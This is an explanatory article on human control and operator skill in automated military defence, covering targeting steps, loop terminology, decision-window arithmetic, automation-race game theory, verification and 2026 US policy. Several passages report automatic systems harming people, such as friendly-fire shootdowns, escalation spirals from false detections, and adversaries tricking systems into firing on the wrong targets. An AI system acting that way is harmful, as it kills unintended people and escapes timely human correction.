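# Human control and operator skill when militaries automate detection and defence

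## How people and machines share the work of military defence

Armed forces protect ships, bases, cities and computer networks with systems that detect attacks and help respond to them. An automated defence system does some or all of this without a person carrying out each step. Examples include radar-guided guns on warships, surface-to-air missile batteries, launchers on tanks that shoot down incoming rockets, and software that blocks intruders on a network. Bode and Watts (2021) report in *Meaning-less Human Control* that at least 89 militaries operate air defence systems.

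Militaries automate defence in large part because there is so little time to respond. A defender's decision window is the time between detecting a threat and the last moment when a response can still work. A missile that flies 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 30 kilometres from a ship will arrive in 100 seconds. The window closes well before that because the ship's interceptor needs time to reach the missile.

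### One missile, from detection to the last shot

*Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) divides the work of a modern destroyer's combat system into detecting, controlling and engaging. A finer division has seven steps: detect the object, track it, identify it, rank it by threat, assign a weapon, fire, and assess the result.

Machines do almost all of the detection. The ship's radar registers a return, and other ships, aircraft and satellites may send their own data. People choose beforehand which sensors to run and where to direct them. They also contribute knowledge that the computer handles poorly, such as intelligence reports, which often give the first warning of an attack. Bath wrote in 2020 that combat systems did little to combine such reports numerically with the ship's own radar data.

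The computer then works out which returns belong together and joins them into a track, which represents one detected object that the system follows and must identify. The track holds all the system's data on the object, including its position, speed and probable type. Errors can start at this stage because missiles flying close together are hard to tell apart, and bad weather can produce a track with no object behind it. An operator can delete a false track by hand or let the system do it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a setting on Aegis, a US Navy air-defence system, that automatically removes tracks matching preset criteria for clutter.

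Next, the track needs a label, such as friend, unknown or hostile. The evidence includes the object's location, speed, course and electronic emissions, and its reply to identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends an electronic query to check whether an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, or a friend whose equipment has failed. In manual mode a sailor weighs this evidence and assigns the label, while in automatic mode the computer assigns it using stored rules, which the US Navy calls doctrine. On Aegis, according to Kahn and colleagues, several sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

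If ten tracks are hostile, the crew has to know which to deal with first. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes software that gives each aircraft a threat value, based on the threat it poses to assets on the ground, and uses those values to propose engagements, meaning the use of a weapon or other countermeasure against a track. Such software is a decision-support system, which sorts data and recommends an identification, target or action for a person to accept or reject. A person still has to decide which assets to defend and how much each one matters.

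Assigning a weapon to a target is partly arithmetic. The computer works out which missiles, guns or jammers could stop the target, how many the ship has left, and when each would have to fire. Bath uses a simplified formula to explain why ships want several chances at each target. If N missiles attack, and each of L layers of defence stops any one missile with probability p, the chance of stopping them all is [1 − (1 − p)^L]^N. With five missiles and p = 0.7, a single layer stops the whole raid 17 per cent of the time, two layers 62 per cent, and three layers 87 per cent. The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, which is more plausible when they use different technologies. A crew that spends 30 seconds confirming an identification may lose the chance to use its outermost layer, which lowers the odds of stopping the raid.

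Then a person or the machine gives the order to fire. Afterwards the sensors search for the target again, and if they confirm that it was destroyed, the ship can save the weapons it had reserved for the inner layers of defence. On some systems the machine also assesses whether the target was destroyed. A person may decide whether to shoot again, and later whether the rules need changing.

### In, on and out of the loop

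The usual terms for human control over firing describe a person's position relative to the "loop" of sensing and acting. In the earlier missile example, the missile is 50 seconds away, has been labelled hostile and has an interceptor assigned. If an officer is in the loop, nothing launches until the officer approves this engagement. If the officer is on the loop, the computer launches once the track meets its preset conditions, and the officer can only watch and stop it. If people are out of the loop, no one has any part in the firing decision at that moment. A sea mine is the clearest example, since the crew that laid it may be hundreds of miles away when a ship sets it off.

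These phrases describe a mode of operation, and many systems can switch between modes in minutes. They also do not match official categories neatly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates "out of the loop" with the definition of an autonomous weapon in Directive 3000.09, the US policy on the subject. Yet the directive itself, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts as autonomous any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, including weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A ship's gun that selects its own targets while a sailor stands ready to stop it is therefore both "autonomous" and "on the loop". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) finds that almost all autonomous weapons have a human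 operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene.

A formal right to approve or veto may amount to very little. SIPRI (2020), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sets out four degrees of human deliberation over a target, borrowing from work by Daniele Amoroso and colleagues:

- People deliberate about a target before every use of force.
- The system offers a list of targets and people choose from it.
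- The system picks the target and people must approve.
- The system picks and attacks, and people can cancel.

In the two middle cases a person is nominally in the loop. But if that person merely rubber-stamps the machine's calculation, the weapon could in effect be an autonomous one "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. Human control here means the ability of people to understand, decide and change what a system does in time to affect the outcome. An officer who has four seconds left to act on a recommendation and cannot see the evidence behind it has little control, whether described as "in" or "on" the loop.

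Supervising machines also takes people. SIPRI cites Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's staffing rule for military robots, which calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload, and one safety officer. A single armed vehicle would need three people, because one operator cannot reliably watch the weapon, its surroundings and its state of repair at once.

### Three places where people exercise control

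People shape an engagement long before the moment of firing, though that moment attracts most of the attention. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, distinguishes the stages of design and development, operational planning, and tactical engagement. SIPRI similarly distinguishes control in design, in deployment and in use.

During design and testing, engineers decide what kinds of object a system can attack, what information the operator's screen displays, and whether a stop command works fast enough to be useful. Testers then check whether the system behaves as intended. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, strongly emphasises this stage, arguing that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a military has fielded a system.

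Commanders choose the rules and settings before an attack. For the destroyer, they might allow automatic fire until dawn, but only at objects that exceed a certain speed, are on a closing course inside a marked zone, and send no IFF reply. They might also warn civilian aircraft away from the area. Finally, at the moment of engagement, an operator looks at the particular track and approves, refuses or intervenes.

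People who lose control at that last moment can still have it at the earlier two. If the commander's rule covers only incoming missiles, the computer that fires under it is carrying out a decision the commander has already made. According to the ICRC's legal analysis, users must judge before activating the weapon whether every strike it might make would be lawful, because nobody chooses the individual target afterwards, and they can do so only with tight limits on target type, area and duration.

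Researchers disagree about how far human control at earlier stages can make up for control at the point of use. Trabucco argues that focusing narrowly on the operator misses opportunities to build human judgement into a weapon, and that requiring positive approval of each attack gives up the advantage of autonomy. SIPRI holds that earlier involvement cannot replace control at the point of use, because the law requires judgements about a specific attack in its circumstances. Bode and Watts go further and call the interaction between operator and machine the decisive element.

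Much depends on how well the people who write the rules can foresee what the system will encounter. Very little in the open sea resembles a missile skimming the waves at 300 metres a second. An aircraft climbing out of an airport shared by civilian aircraft and fighters is a much harder case, and a rule written the night before may fit it badly. Under the third kind of control, nobody has the chance to notice that a particular track is an exception.

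### Automatic modes before and after machine learning

Militaries automated parts of defence long before modern artificial intelligence. During the Second World War the US Navy fitted its guns with a sight that corrected automatically for the target's movement, while a gunner still aimed and fired. Faster aircraft and missiles then reduced the time available to respond. Bode and Watts trace navies' particular concern about this to 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying anti-ship missiles. The Phalanx gun followed, and the US Navy first installed it in 1980 on the aircraft carrier Coral Sea. According to the Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and assess whether it has destroyed them, on its own. At its top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, it empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds.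 Aegis and the US Army's Patriot missile system have also had automatic modes for decades.

Older systems of this kind mostly apply rules that people wrote, such as how to respond to a track at a given speed and distance. Machine learning derives its rules from many examples, which helps where nobody can write the rule down. It can classify images and signals, for instance to tell a small drone from a bird on camera. It can also combine data from sensors that disagree, and recommend actions by comparing more options than a crew has time to consider. However, its users can less easily see why it gave a particular answer, and SIPRI describes such software as typically far more opaque than rule-based software.

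Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the US National Defense University, argue in *Losing the Loop* that automation affects even people who still make every decision themselves. In their view, as software ranks and filters more of the information before operators see it, operators become supervisors, and authority shifts to the people who design and authorise the system. The essay reports no measurements, but it identifies a shift that a count of who pressed the button would miss.

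### Errors of reliance and loss of skill

Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an operator to follow a wrong recommendation, which Kahn and colleagues call an error of commission, or to miss something because the machine did not flag it, which they call an error of omission.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's advice even when following it would be better. SIPRI describes a similar problem, under-trust, which usually develops when operators associate a system with false alarms and errors.

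Skill decay is the decline of a learned skill through lack of practice. A sailor who has not identified tracks by hand for a year may have become slower or less accurate at it.

Deskilling occurs when a person's skill decays, or never develops, because a machine has taken over the task. The term therefore includes recruits who have only ever watched the computer identify tracks.

### Four claims

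A common account of automated defence runs as follows. An opponent fields AI, the defender automates to keep up, machines take over the decisions, and the crews forget how to do the work. It joins together four claims:

- Pressure: an opponent's AI pushes a defender to automate.
- Adoption: the defender does so.
- Transfer: decisions move from operators to machines.
- Skill loss: operators become less able to do the task themselves.

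Each can be true while the others are false. Fast missiles were reason enough to adopt Phalanx in 1980, without an opponent's AI. A navy that automates today might have the same reason, be short of sailors, or face large numbers of cheap drones with no AI aboard. Showing that an enemy's automation pressured the navy to automate requires evidence of motive, such as planning documents or testimony from the decision-makers, and some reason to think they would have chosen differently against a less automated enemy.

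Adoption is the easiest of the four to document because contracts and deployments leave records, but those records do not establish transfer. A crew can have an automatic mode and leave it switched off, and Kahn and colleagues found that the US Army and Navy governed very similar automated systems in different ways. Transfer can also happen in manual mode if the crew approves whatever the screen recommends. Detecting it requires knowing whether a person or the machine identified the track and chose to fire, how often operators overrode the machine, and which of these choices people had already made when they configured the system.

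Skill loss needs another kind of evidence. Operators who leave identification to the computer on watch may still practise it by hand in a simulator every week. Operators on a ship that never uses its automatic modes may meet so few real threats that their skill fades anyway, which would be skill decay without deskilling. The direct test is to switch the automation off and compare the crew's performance with its own at an earlier date, or with that of a similar crew that never had the automation.

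## Theoretical reasons why an opponent's AI creates pressure to automate

An opponent's AI may push a defender to automate for two reasons. In a battle, attacks may be too fast or too numerous for people to approve each response. When planning in peacetime, a country may automate because it expects a rival to do so.

### Time and number

Four quantities determine the decision window, T:

T = (D − d) / v − f

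The defender detects the attacker at distance D, and the last useful range, d, is the closest distance at which a hit still protects the target. The attacker's speed is v, and the interceptor's flight time is f. An operator who needs s seconds to examine each track and approve an engagement can deal with T / s tracks, rounded down, in a window of T seconds.

Suppose a base detects drones at 5 km and has to hit them at least 1 km away. The drones fly at 50 metres a second, an interceptor takes 20 seconds to reach them, and an operator spends 15 seconds on each track. The drones cover the 4 km in 80 seconds. The interceptor needs 20 of those seconds, which leaves each operator 60, enough for four tracks. A raid of 20 drones arriving together therefore requires five operators. If the drones fly at 100 metres a second, they cover the distance in 40 seconds. Each operator then has 20 seconds,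 enough for only one track, so the base needs 20 operators.

Doubling the drones' speed cut the window by two-thirds because the interceptor takes 20 seconds however fast the drones fly. At about 114 metres a second, the window is 15 seconds, just long enough for one approval. Above that speed, no number of operators is enough. At 200 metres a second, no time is left, and an automatic system would fail too. In this example, automatic approval is necessary only between those two speeds, though against slower drones it reduces the number of operators needed.

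Missile-defence engineers reason similarly. In Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem*, a faster attacker leaves the defender less space to fight in, and the defending system's reaction time determines how soon it can launch. In their example, radar detects a missile 56 km away, flying at the speed of sound. It would arrive in a little under three minutes.

Grigoraș and Mușat write in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements* that operators of current counter-drone systems examine each radar track by hand and activate weapons one at a time. While they deal with one drone, others in the swarm get through. DefenceTalk reports that Colonel Marc Pelini of the US counter-drone office has also cited future swarms as a reason for faster systems. Grigoraș and Mușat give no timings, so their article does not show how long these delays are.

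Human approval is only one possible limit on how many attackers a defence can handle. In *Battle Group Air Defense Analysis*, a 1981 article on protecting groups of warships, Farris and Hunt calculated how many attackers the ships' weapons could handle. They multiplied the engagements each ship can carry out per minute by the minutes available and the number of ships, then divided by the average number of times a ship has to engage each target. With ten engagements a minute, one minute, one ship and 1.25 engagements per target, the answer is eight. If one officer took 15 seconds to approve each engagement, the rate would fall to four a minute and the ship would handle about three attackers. Automatic approval would bring that back to eight, still leaving 52 of the 60 attackers in the raid that Farris and Hunt consider.

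These formulas contain no term for AI, so an opponent's AI adds pressure only if it makes attacks faster, larger, better coordinated or harder to stop by other means. It probably will. A drone that flies itself needs no pilot, so an attacker can launch more of them with the same number of people, and software can time them to arrive together. Autonomy also makes jamming less effective. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) explains that jamming the radio link forces a remotely piloted drone to return home or fall out of the sky, while a drone that guides itself over the last stretch can carry on. The defender therefore has to hit that drone instead of jamming it.

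The calculation holds only if operators handle one track at a time, at a steady pace, with weapons ready to fire. Evidence against it would include a crew that approved every engagement and still stopped as many drones as a crew using automation against the same raid, or records showing that drones got through because sensors missed them or launchers were empty. Delays can also occur well before anyone has to approve an engagement. Defense-Aerospace's *RAND and Joint Counter‑UAS Office Run Six Exercises on Homeland Drone Defense* reports that one controller in US exercises on defending domestic bases waited nine minutes for imagery that should have taken ten seconds.

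### The automation game

Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, raised the peacetime argument in 2016 when he asked how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, calls this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, and they respond in kind. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) quotes Work's partial answer, which was that the United States would delegate lethal authority only where events move too fast for humans to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. He added that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" would force new decisions.

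A simple two-player game shows when this reasoning holds. Countries A and B each choose whether to keep human approval or automate, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff is listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| A's choice | B's choice | If automating alone wins an edge | If automating alone brings accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep approval | Keep approval | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
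| Keep approval | Automate | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Automate | Keep approval | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Automate | Automate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival militaries, A and B, each choose whether to keep human approval or automate, and a side that automates alone gains an edge. If B keeps human approval, A's payoff is 3 if it does the same and 4 if it automates. If B automates, A's payoff is 0 if it keeps approval and 1 if it automates. Whatever B does, A does better by automating, and the same is true for B. Both therefore automate and get 1, although each would get 3 if both kept human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise of restraint would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

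Now suppose that a country that automates alone gets 2 instead of 4, because its system shoots down friendly aircraft or starts fights that nobody wanted. If B keeps human approval, A does best by keeping it too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B automates, A still does best by automating, getting 1 instead of 0. This is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual automation are both stable and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

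If A believes that B will keep human approval with probability p, keeping approval is worth 3p to A on average, and automating is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Keeping approval is therefore the better choice when p is above one half. This threshold rises if being the only side with human approval is worse for A. If that outcome were worth −4 instead of 0, A would have to be more than 83 per cent sure that B would keep approval.

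*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents lethal autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Which game fits automated defence depends on how much accidents would harm the country that automates, and on whether its leaders take that harm seriously.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that militaries want systems that work, which gives them a reason to avoid serious safety flaws. But he also expects a period of overconfidence early in a technology's life, when people believe it performs better than it does. Overconfident leaders would act as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma even if the real payoffs were those of a stag hunt. *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in Strategic Studies Quarterly, similarly predicts that AI's effect on stability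 will depend heavily on what states believe it can do.

Scharre is less sure that fear of accidents restrains anyone. He cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition because of schedule pressure. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the case shows that a military will compromise on safety, but not that a rival made it do so.

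The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt predict different behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country automates even when it is certain that its rival has not. It would count against this model if a country had a workable automatic mode but kept human approval for years while certain that its rival had not automated. In a stag hunt, a country's choice depends on what it believes about the rival, so it would count against that model if the country's plans stayed the same when its intelligence about the rival changed.

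Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two countries can sustain restraint if they face the same choice repeatedly. A country that cheats by automating gains one point in that round, but if the other side then automates for good, the cheater gets 1 point instead of 3 in every later round. This punishment depends on the other side noticing the cheating.

### Why rivals cannot easily check each other's software

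Altmann and Sauer explain why cheating may go unnoticed. A weapon that waits for human approval may look identical from the outside to one that does not, and the difference may be a checkbox on an operator's screen. States will not let a rival inspect their weapons' software, and even if one did, its crews could change the setting back minutes after the inspection.

Nuclear inspectors had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Russian missiles that looked identical, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet yield evidence that experts would generally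 accept as conclusive.

Lamberth and Scharre (2023) are more hopeful in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They suggest intrusive inspections, restrictions on computing infrastructure, and limits on things that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight, payload or autonomous behaviour. Limits on size or weight might work for a class of small armed drones, but they would not work for a ship's gun with manual and automatic modes, because its size and weight are the same in both.

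Lamberth and Scharre quote the scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who point out that the openness needed to prove compliance through inspection can also expose a military's weaknesses. An inspector who confirmed that a missile battery waits for human approval might also learn how long approval takes, and therefore how fast an attack must be to arrive before approval is given.

Altmann and Sauer propose checking compliance after the event. Each weapon would carry a "glass box" that records the data passing between the system and its operators, and a state suspected of cheating would hand encrypted records to an international body. That could discourage cheating between countries that expect to deal with each other for decades, but it would not help a fleet that had trusted its rival and lost the first battle. One question raised in a War on the Rocks essay on verifying AI agreements is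 whether detection would come soon enough to be useful. That would be difficult when a crew can change modes in minutes.

The verification argument would be much weaker if inspectors showed in a trial that they could reliably tell which mode a weapon was in without learning how to defeat it.

### How automatic systems could escalate a crisis

If both countries automate, their systems may react to each other. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of autonomous weapons close together during a political crisis. The software on each side has to respond to signs of an attack within a split second, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and start shooting.

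If both sides automate their responses, people might have little time to intervene. Suppose each side's software answers every apparent launch with two launches of its own, and each reply takes two seconds. One false detection produces two launches, then four, then eight. The tenth reply comes after 20 seconds and consists of 1,024 launches. An officer who needs half a minute to understand what is happening would step in too late.

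This spiral depends on one side treating the other's responses as attacks. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles gives the enemy's software little to react to, so the argument is weak for a ship's last-ditch defences. It is stronger for systems that automatically fire back at the source of an attack, which Altmann and Sauer say blur the line between defence and offence. They accept that the spiral also requires both sides to have such systems.

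Their examples of runaway interaction come from commerce. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in the "flash crash" of US share prices in May 2010, which continued until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Scharre adds that a financial regulator can force competing traders to accept circuit breakers, but states would have to agree on them among themselves.

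During the Cold War, people had time to catch false alarms. Sunlight reflecting off clouds once triggered a warning of nuclear attack, and so did training tapes that someone loaded into an early-warning system by accident. Missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours, Altmann and Sauer note, so officers could check again and find the mistake. Two swarms at close range would leave no time for such checks.

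Fear of machine-speed war might also change decisions that people still make themselves. Fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory, Horowitz told a seminar summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*. In his 2026 article, he describes how leaders who expect a very rapid defeat might authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as they receive warning of an attack. But he adds that leaders who are confident their nuclear forces would survive a first strike have less reason to take such risks, and that software that detects a launch earlier would give them more time to think. He says the evidence needed to choose between these accounts does not yet exist.

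The fear of escalation would look exaggerated if automatic systems repeatedly encountered each other and recorded false alarms without exchanging fire, or if their supervisors regularly stopped them in time.

### The claim that human approval loses wars

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, takes the argument about speed furthest, writing in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that any military that insists on keeping people in the loop, or even on it, "will lose". In his scenario, both sides have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. Millions of software agents direct thousands of drone swarms and rewrite their own tactics as they fight. A force that slows down to let people intervene is destroyed while it waits, and the first decisive battles may be over before a president can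 make a decision. Lacey thinks a delay in AGI would matter little, because militaries can train AI specifically for war.

He still leaves people the decision to start a war. Staff officers would also write a statement of the commander's intent, perhaps tens of thousands of pages long, which the AI would follow for the rest of the war. People would thus control design and planning but give up control at the moment of engagement.

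Lacey focuses on battles lost through hesitation and says much less about those lost through mistakes. An automatic system might shoot down its own side's aircraft or use up its ammunition on decoys. Altmann and Sauer observe that the danger of friendly fire happening too fast for anyone to stop gives militaries a reason to keep people involved. Lacey concedes that AGI may be brittle when it encounters something outside its training data. People also make mistakes, especially when tired, angry or poorly trained, and Horowitz thinks algorithms might reduce such errors. A comparison of automatic systems with human operators therefore has to include error rates as well as speed, but Lacey gives no error rates.

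A defender who is short of time can also try to gain more. The imaginary base with its 20 drones again serves as an example.

| Situation | Decision window | Tracks per operator | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones at 50 m/s | 60 s | 4 | 5 |
| Drones at 100 m/s | 20 s | 1 | 20 |
| 100 m/s, but detected at 9 km instead of 5 km | 60 s | 4 | 5 |
| 100 m/s, but each approval takes 5 s instead of 15 s | 20 s | 4 | 5 |

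Sensors that reach 4 km further bring the crew back down to five. Software that gathers the evidence and lets an operator approve in five seconds does the same, but operators may rubber-stamp what it presents. Adding operators stops helping once the window is shorter than the time one approval takes.

Outer layers of defence can spread an attack over a longer time. In Farris and Hunt's calculation, a ship that can engage eight attackers arriving together can engage 40 if they arrive over four minutes. Five such ships cannot engage 60 simultaneous attackers, but by the same formula they could if aircraft further out spread the attack over 30 seconds. A second chance to fire also saves ammunition. To destroy each of 60 targets with 99 per cent probability, using missiles that hit half the time, ships need 420 missiles if they have one opportunity to fire and about 251 on average if they have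 two.

Other defences avoid the queue. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe high-power microwave weapons that can disable many small drones at once, so a single approval could cover a whole swarm. Nets and shelters need no approval. But microwave weapons reach only a few kilometres and may damage friendly electronics. Faster decisions would not extend a weapon's range, and short range can be a serious handicap. In the simulated battles of *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), defending drones whose weapons had less than a critical range faced an attacking swarm that was in effect 10 to 100 times larger.

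Much of war does not depend on decisions made in seconds. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that logistics limit the pace of physical war, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed. In his 2021 article, he saw a need for automation in only a few areas at the time, such as defending ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles, and considered its spread into wider operations a much bigger step.

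Even one engagement has slower and faster parts. Grigoraș and Mușat propose that people confirm that a track is hostile, with help from AI, and that the system choose the weapon and fire. If identification took 10 of the operator's 15 seconds, this division would let each operator at the imaginary base handle two of the faster drones instead of one, and the crew would fall from 20 to 10. Full automation would reduce the crew further, but under their proposal a person would still look at every track.

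A fair test of Lacey's claim would match two forces that differ only in whether people approve engagements, and would include surprises that neither side's software had been trained on. If the force with human approval won a good share of these contests, the claim would fail as a general rule. If that force lost only the fights that were over in seconds, the case for removing people would be limited to those fights.

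## What policy documents show about why militaries automate

If an opponent's AI is pushing militaries to automate, we would expect officials to mention it when they explain their orders. The US government issued several orders on military AI and autonomous weapons in 2026. Some cite rivals' AI, while others are about cheap drones, cost or slow purchasing. The standing rules on autonomous weapons predate these orders and already allow automated defence against fast attacks, whether or not the enemy uses AI.

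### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the directive, dated January 2023, requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), US diplomats at the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates. An officer on the open sea might reasonably leave more to the computer than one beside a civilian airport.

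The other requirements are more concrete. Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Its controls must show operators what it is doing and how to switch its functions off. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement.

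Three top officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it enters service. At the first review, before the military commits to buying the weapon, they check that the design leaves room for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that plans for testing exist. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets later change substantially. The deputy defence secretary can waive the whole process "in cases of urgent military need".

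Many automated defences do not need this review. The directive exempts "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems used to select and engage materiel targets" (equipment rather than people) when their purpose is "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The system must provide either "static defense of installations with personnel" or "onboard and/or networked defense of platforms with onboard personnel" (platforms include ships and vehicles). The directive does not specify whether a crewed aircraft counts as materiel. Exempt systems still need testing and a legal review, and commanders cannot use them for other purposes without approval.

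"Time-critical" and "saturation" match the two limits on human approval described earlier, the speed of an attack and the number of attackers. A salvo of simple rockets would fit these terms as well as a self-steering swarm would. Under the directive, testers should plan for a capable enemy, but the directive does not give an opponent's AI as a reason for autonomy.

Much other automation also does not need senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It may still find, track, identify and rank the targets and time the shot. Because "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" counts as a specific group, an operator could apparently approve an entire formation of drones at once without making the weapon autonomous. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it does not cover software that blocks intruders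 on a network.

For these reasons, the number of reviews is a poor measure of adoption. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz, then in charge of the policy at the Pentagon, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process (FedScoop, *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). That could mean the department had built no autonomous weapons of the kind that need review, or that everything it built was exempt. Later figures are not public. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons in connection with the process.

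Some officials have misunderstood the policy. In 2021 Colonel Pelini of the counter-drone office said that existing policy required a person "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". He was "simply wrong", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Five years later a Pentagon official made much the same claim to the news site NOTUS, saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule. When the department released the revised version, Horowitz told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. A counter-drone office that believes the directive requires human authorization may keep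 people in the loop for that reason alone, whatever its opponents are doing.

### The orders of 2026

On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy under his department's secondary name, the Department of War (2026). In it he orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and sets up seven lead projects. One is meant to find new ways of fighting with swarms, and another to develop AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in law. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

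The 30-day target could be hard to meet under the directive if a weapon relied on a commercial model, because each new version might change the weapon's algorithms enough to require another senior review. The department could keep such models out of weapons, accept the delay, or loosen the review rule. Hegseth did tell his AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

On 5 June, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the department 90 days to update it and requires a review every year. The order barely indicates what should change. The new version has to respect the chain of command and fit a general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. "Controllability" here means being able to monitor and correct a system.

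The deadline was 3 September. It appears that no revised text had been published by early December, and it is unclear whether the department has issued one. The January 2023 version remains the latest public one.

Congress was working on its own rules at the same time. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, as Liang reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require weapons to have a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how the software selected its targets. It would also require the Pentagon to keep a register of failures and near misses, which would be valuable evidence of what automated systems do in service if researchers were ever given access to it.

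The same draft directs the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons and would create a command for robotic systems. It would also require a study of how AI use affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". Trump's memorandum orders a training curriculum too, but to teach staff to use AI and keep up with its progress, with no mention of practising tasks by hand. Liang noted in the summer that it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion. The Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its independent testing office by two-thirds.

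On 12 June Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the 90-day deadline. He feared that a hurried revision would weaken testing and lead to autonomous weapons killing American troops, allies or civilians. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trick a hastily fielded system into firing on the wrong people, because a host country could respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and was still waiting when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

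Hegseth's next orders, on countering small drones, came in a memo dated 28 September and released on 2 October. The memo tackles delays in getting counter-drone equipment into use, including slow safety reviews and waits for permission to use radio frequencies. It also aims to cut the time needed to authorise tested software from months to days or weeks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). A corrected copy dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The reported corrections only changed which government lawyers handle the reviews.

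These memos speed up approval of equipment and of requests to use it. They could put a jammer on a base sooner, but the jammer's settings and the base's own rules determine whether a person or a computer decides to use it against a particular track.

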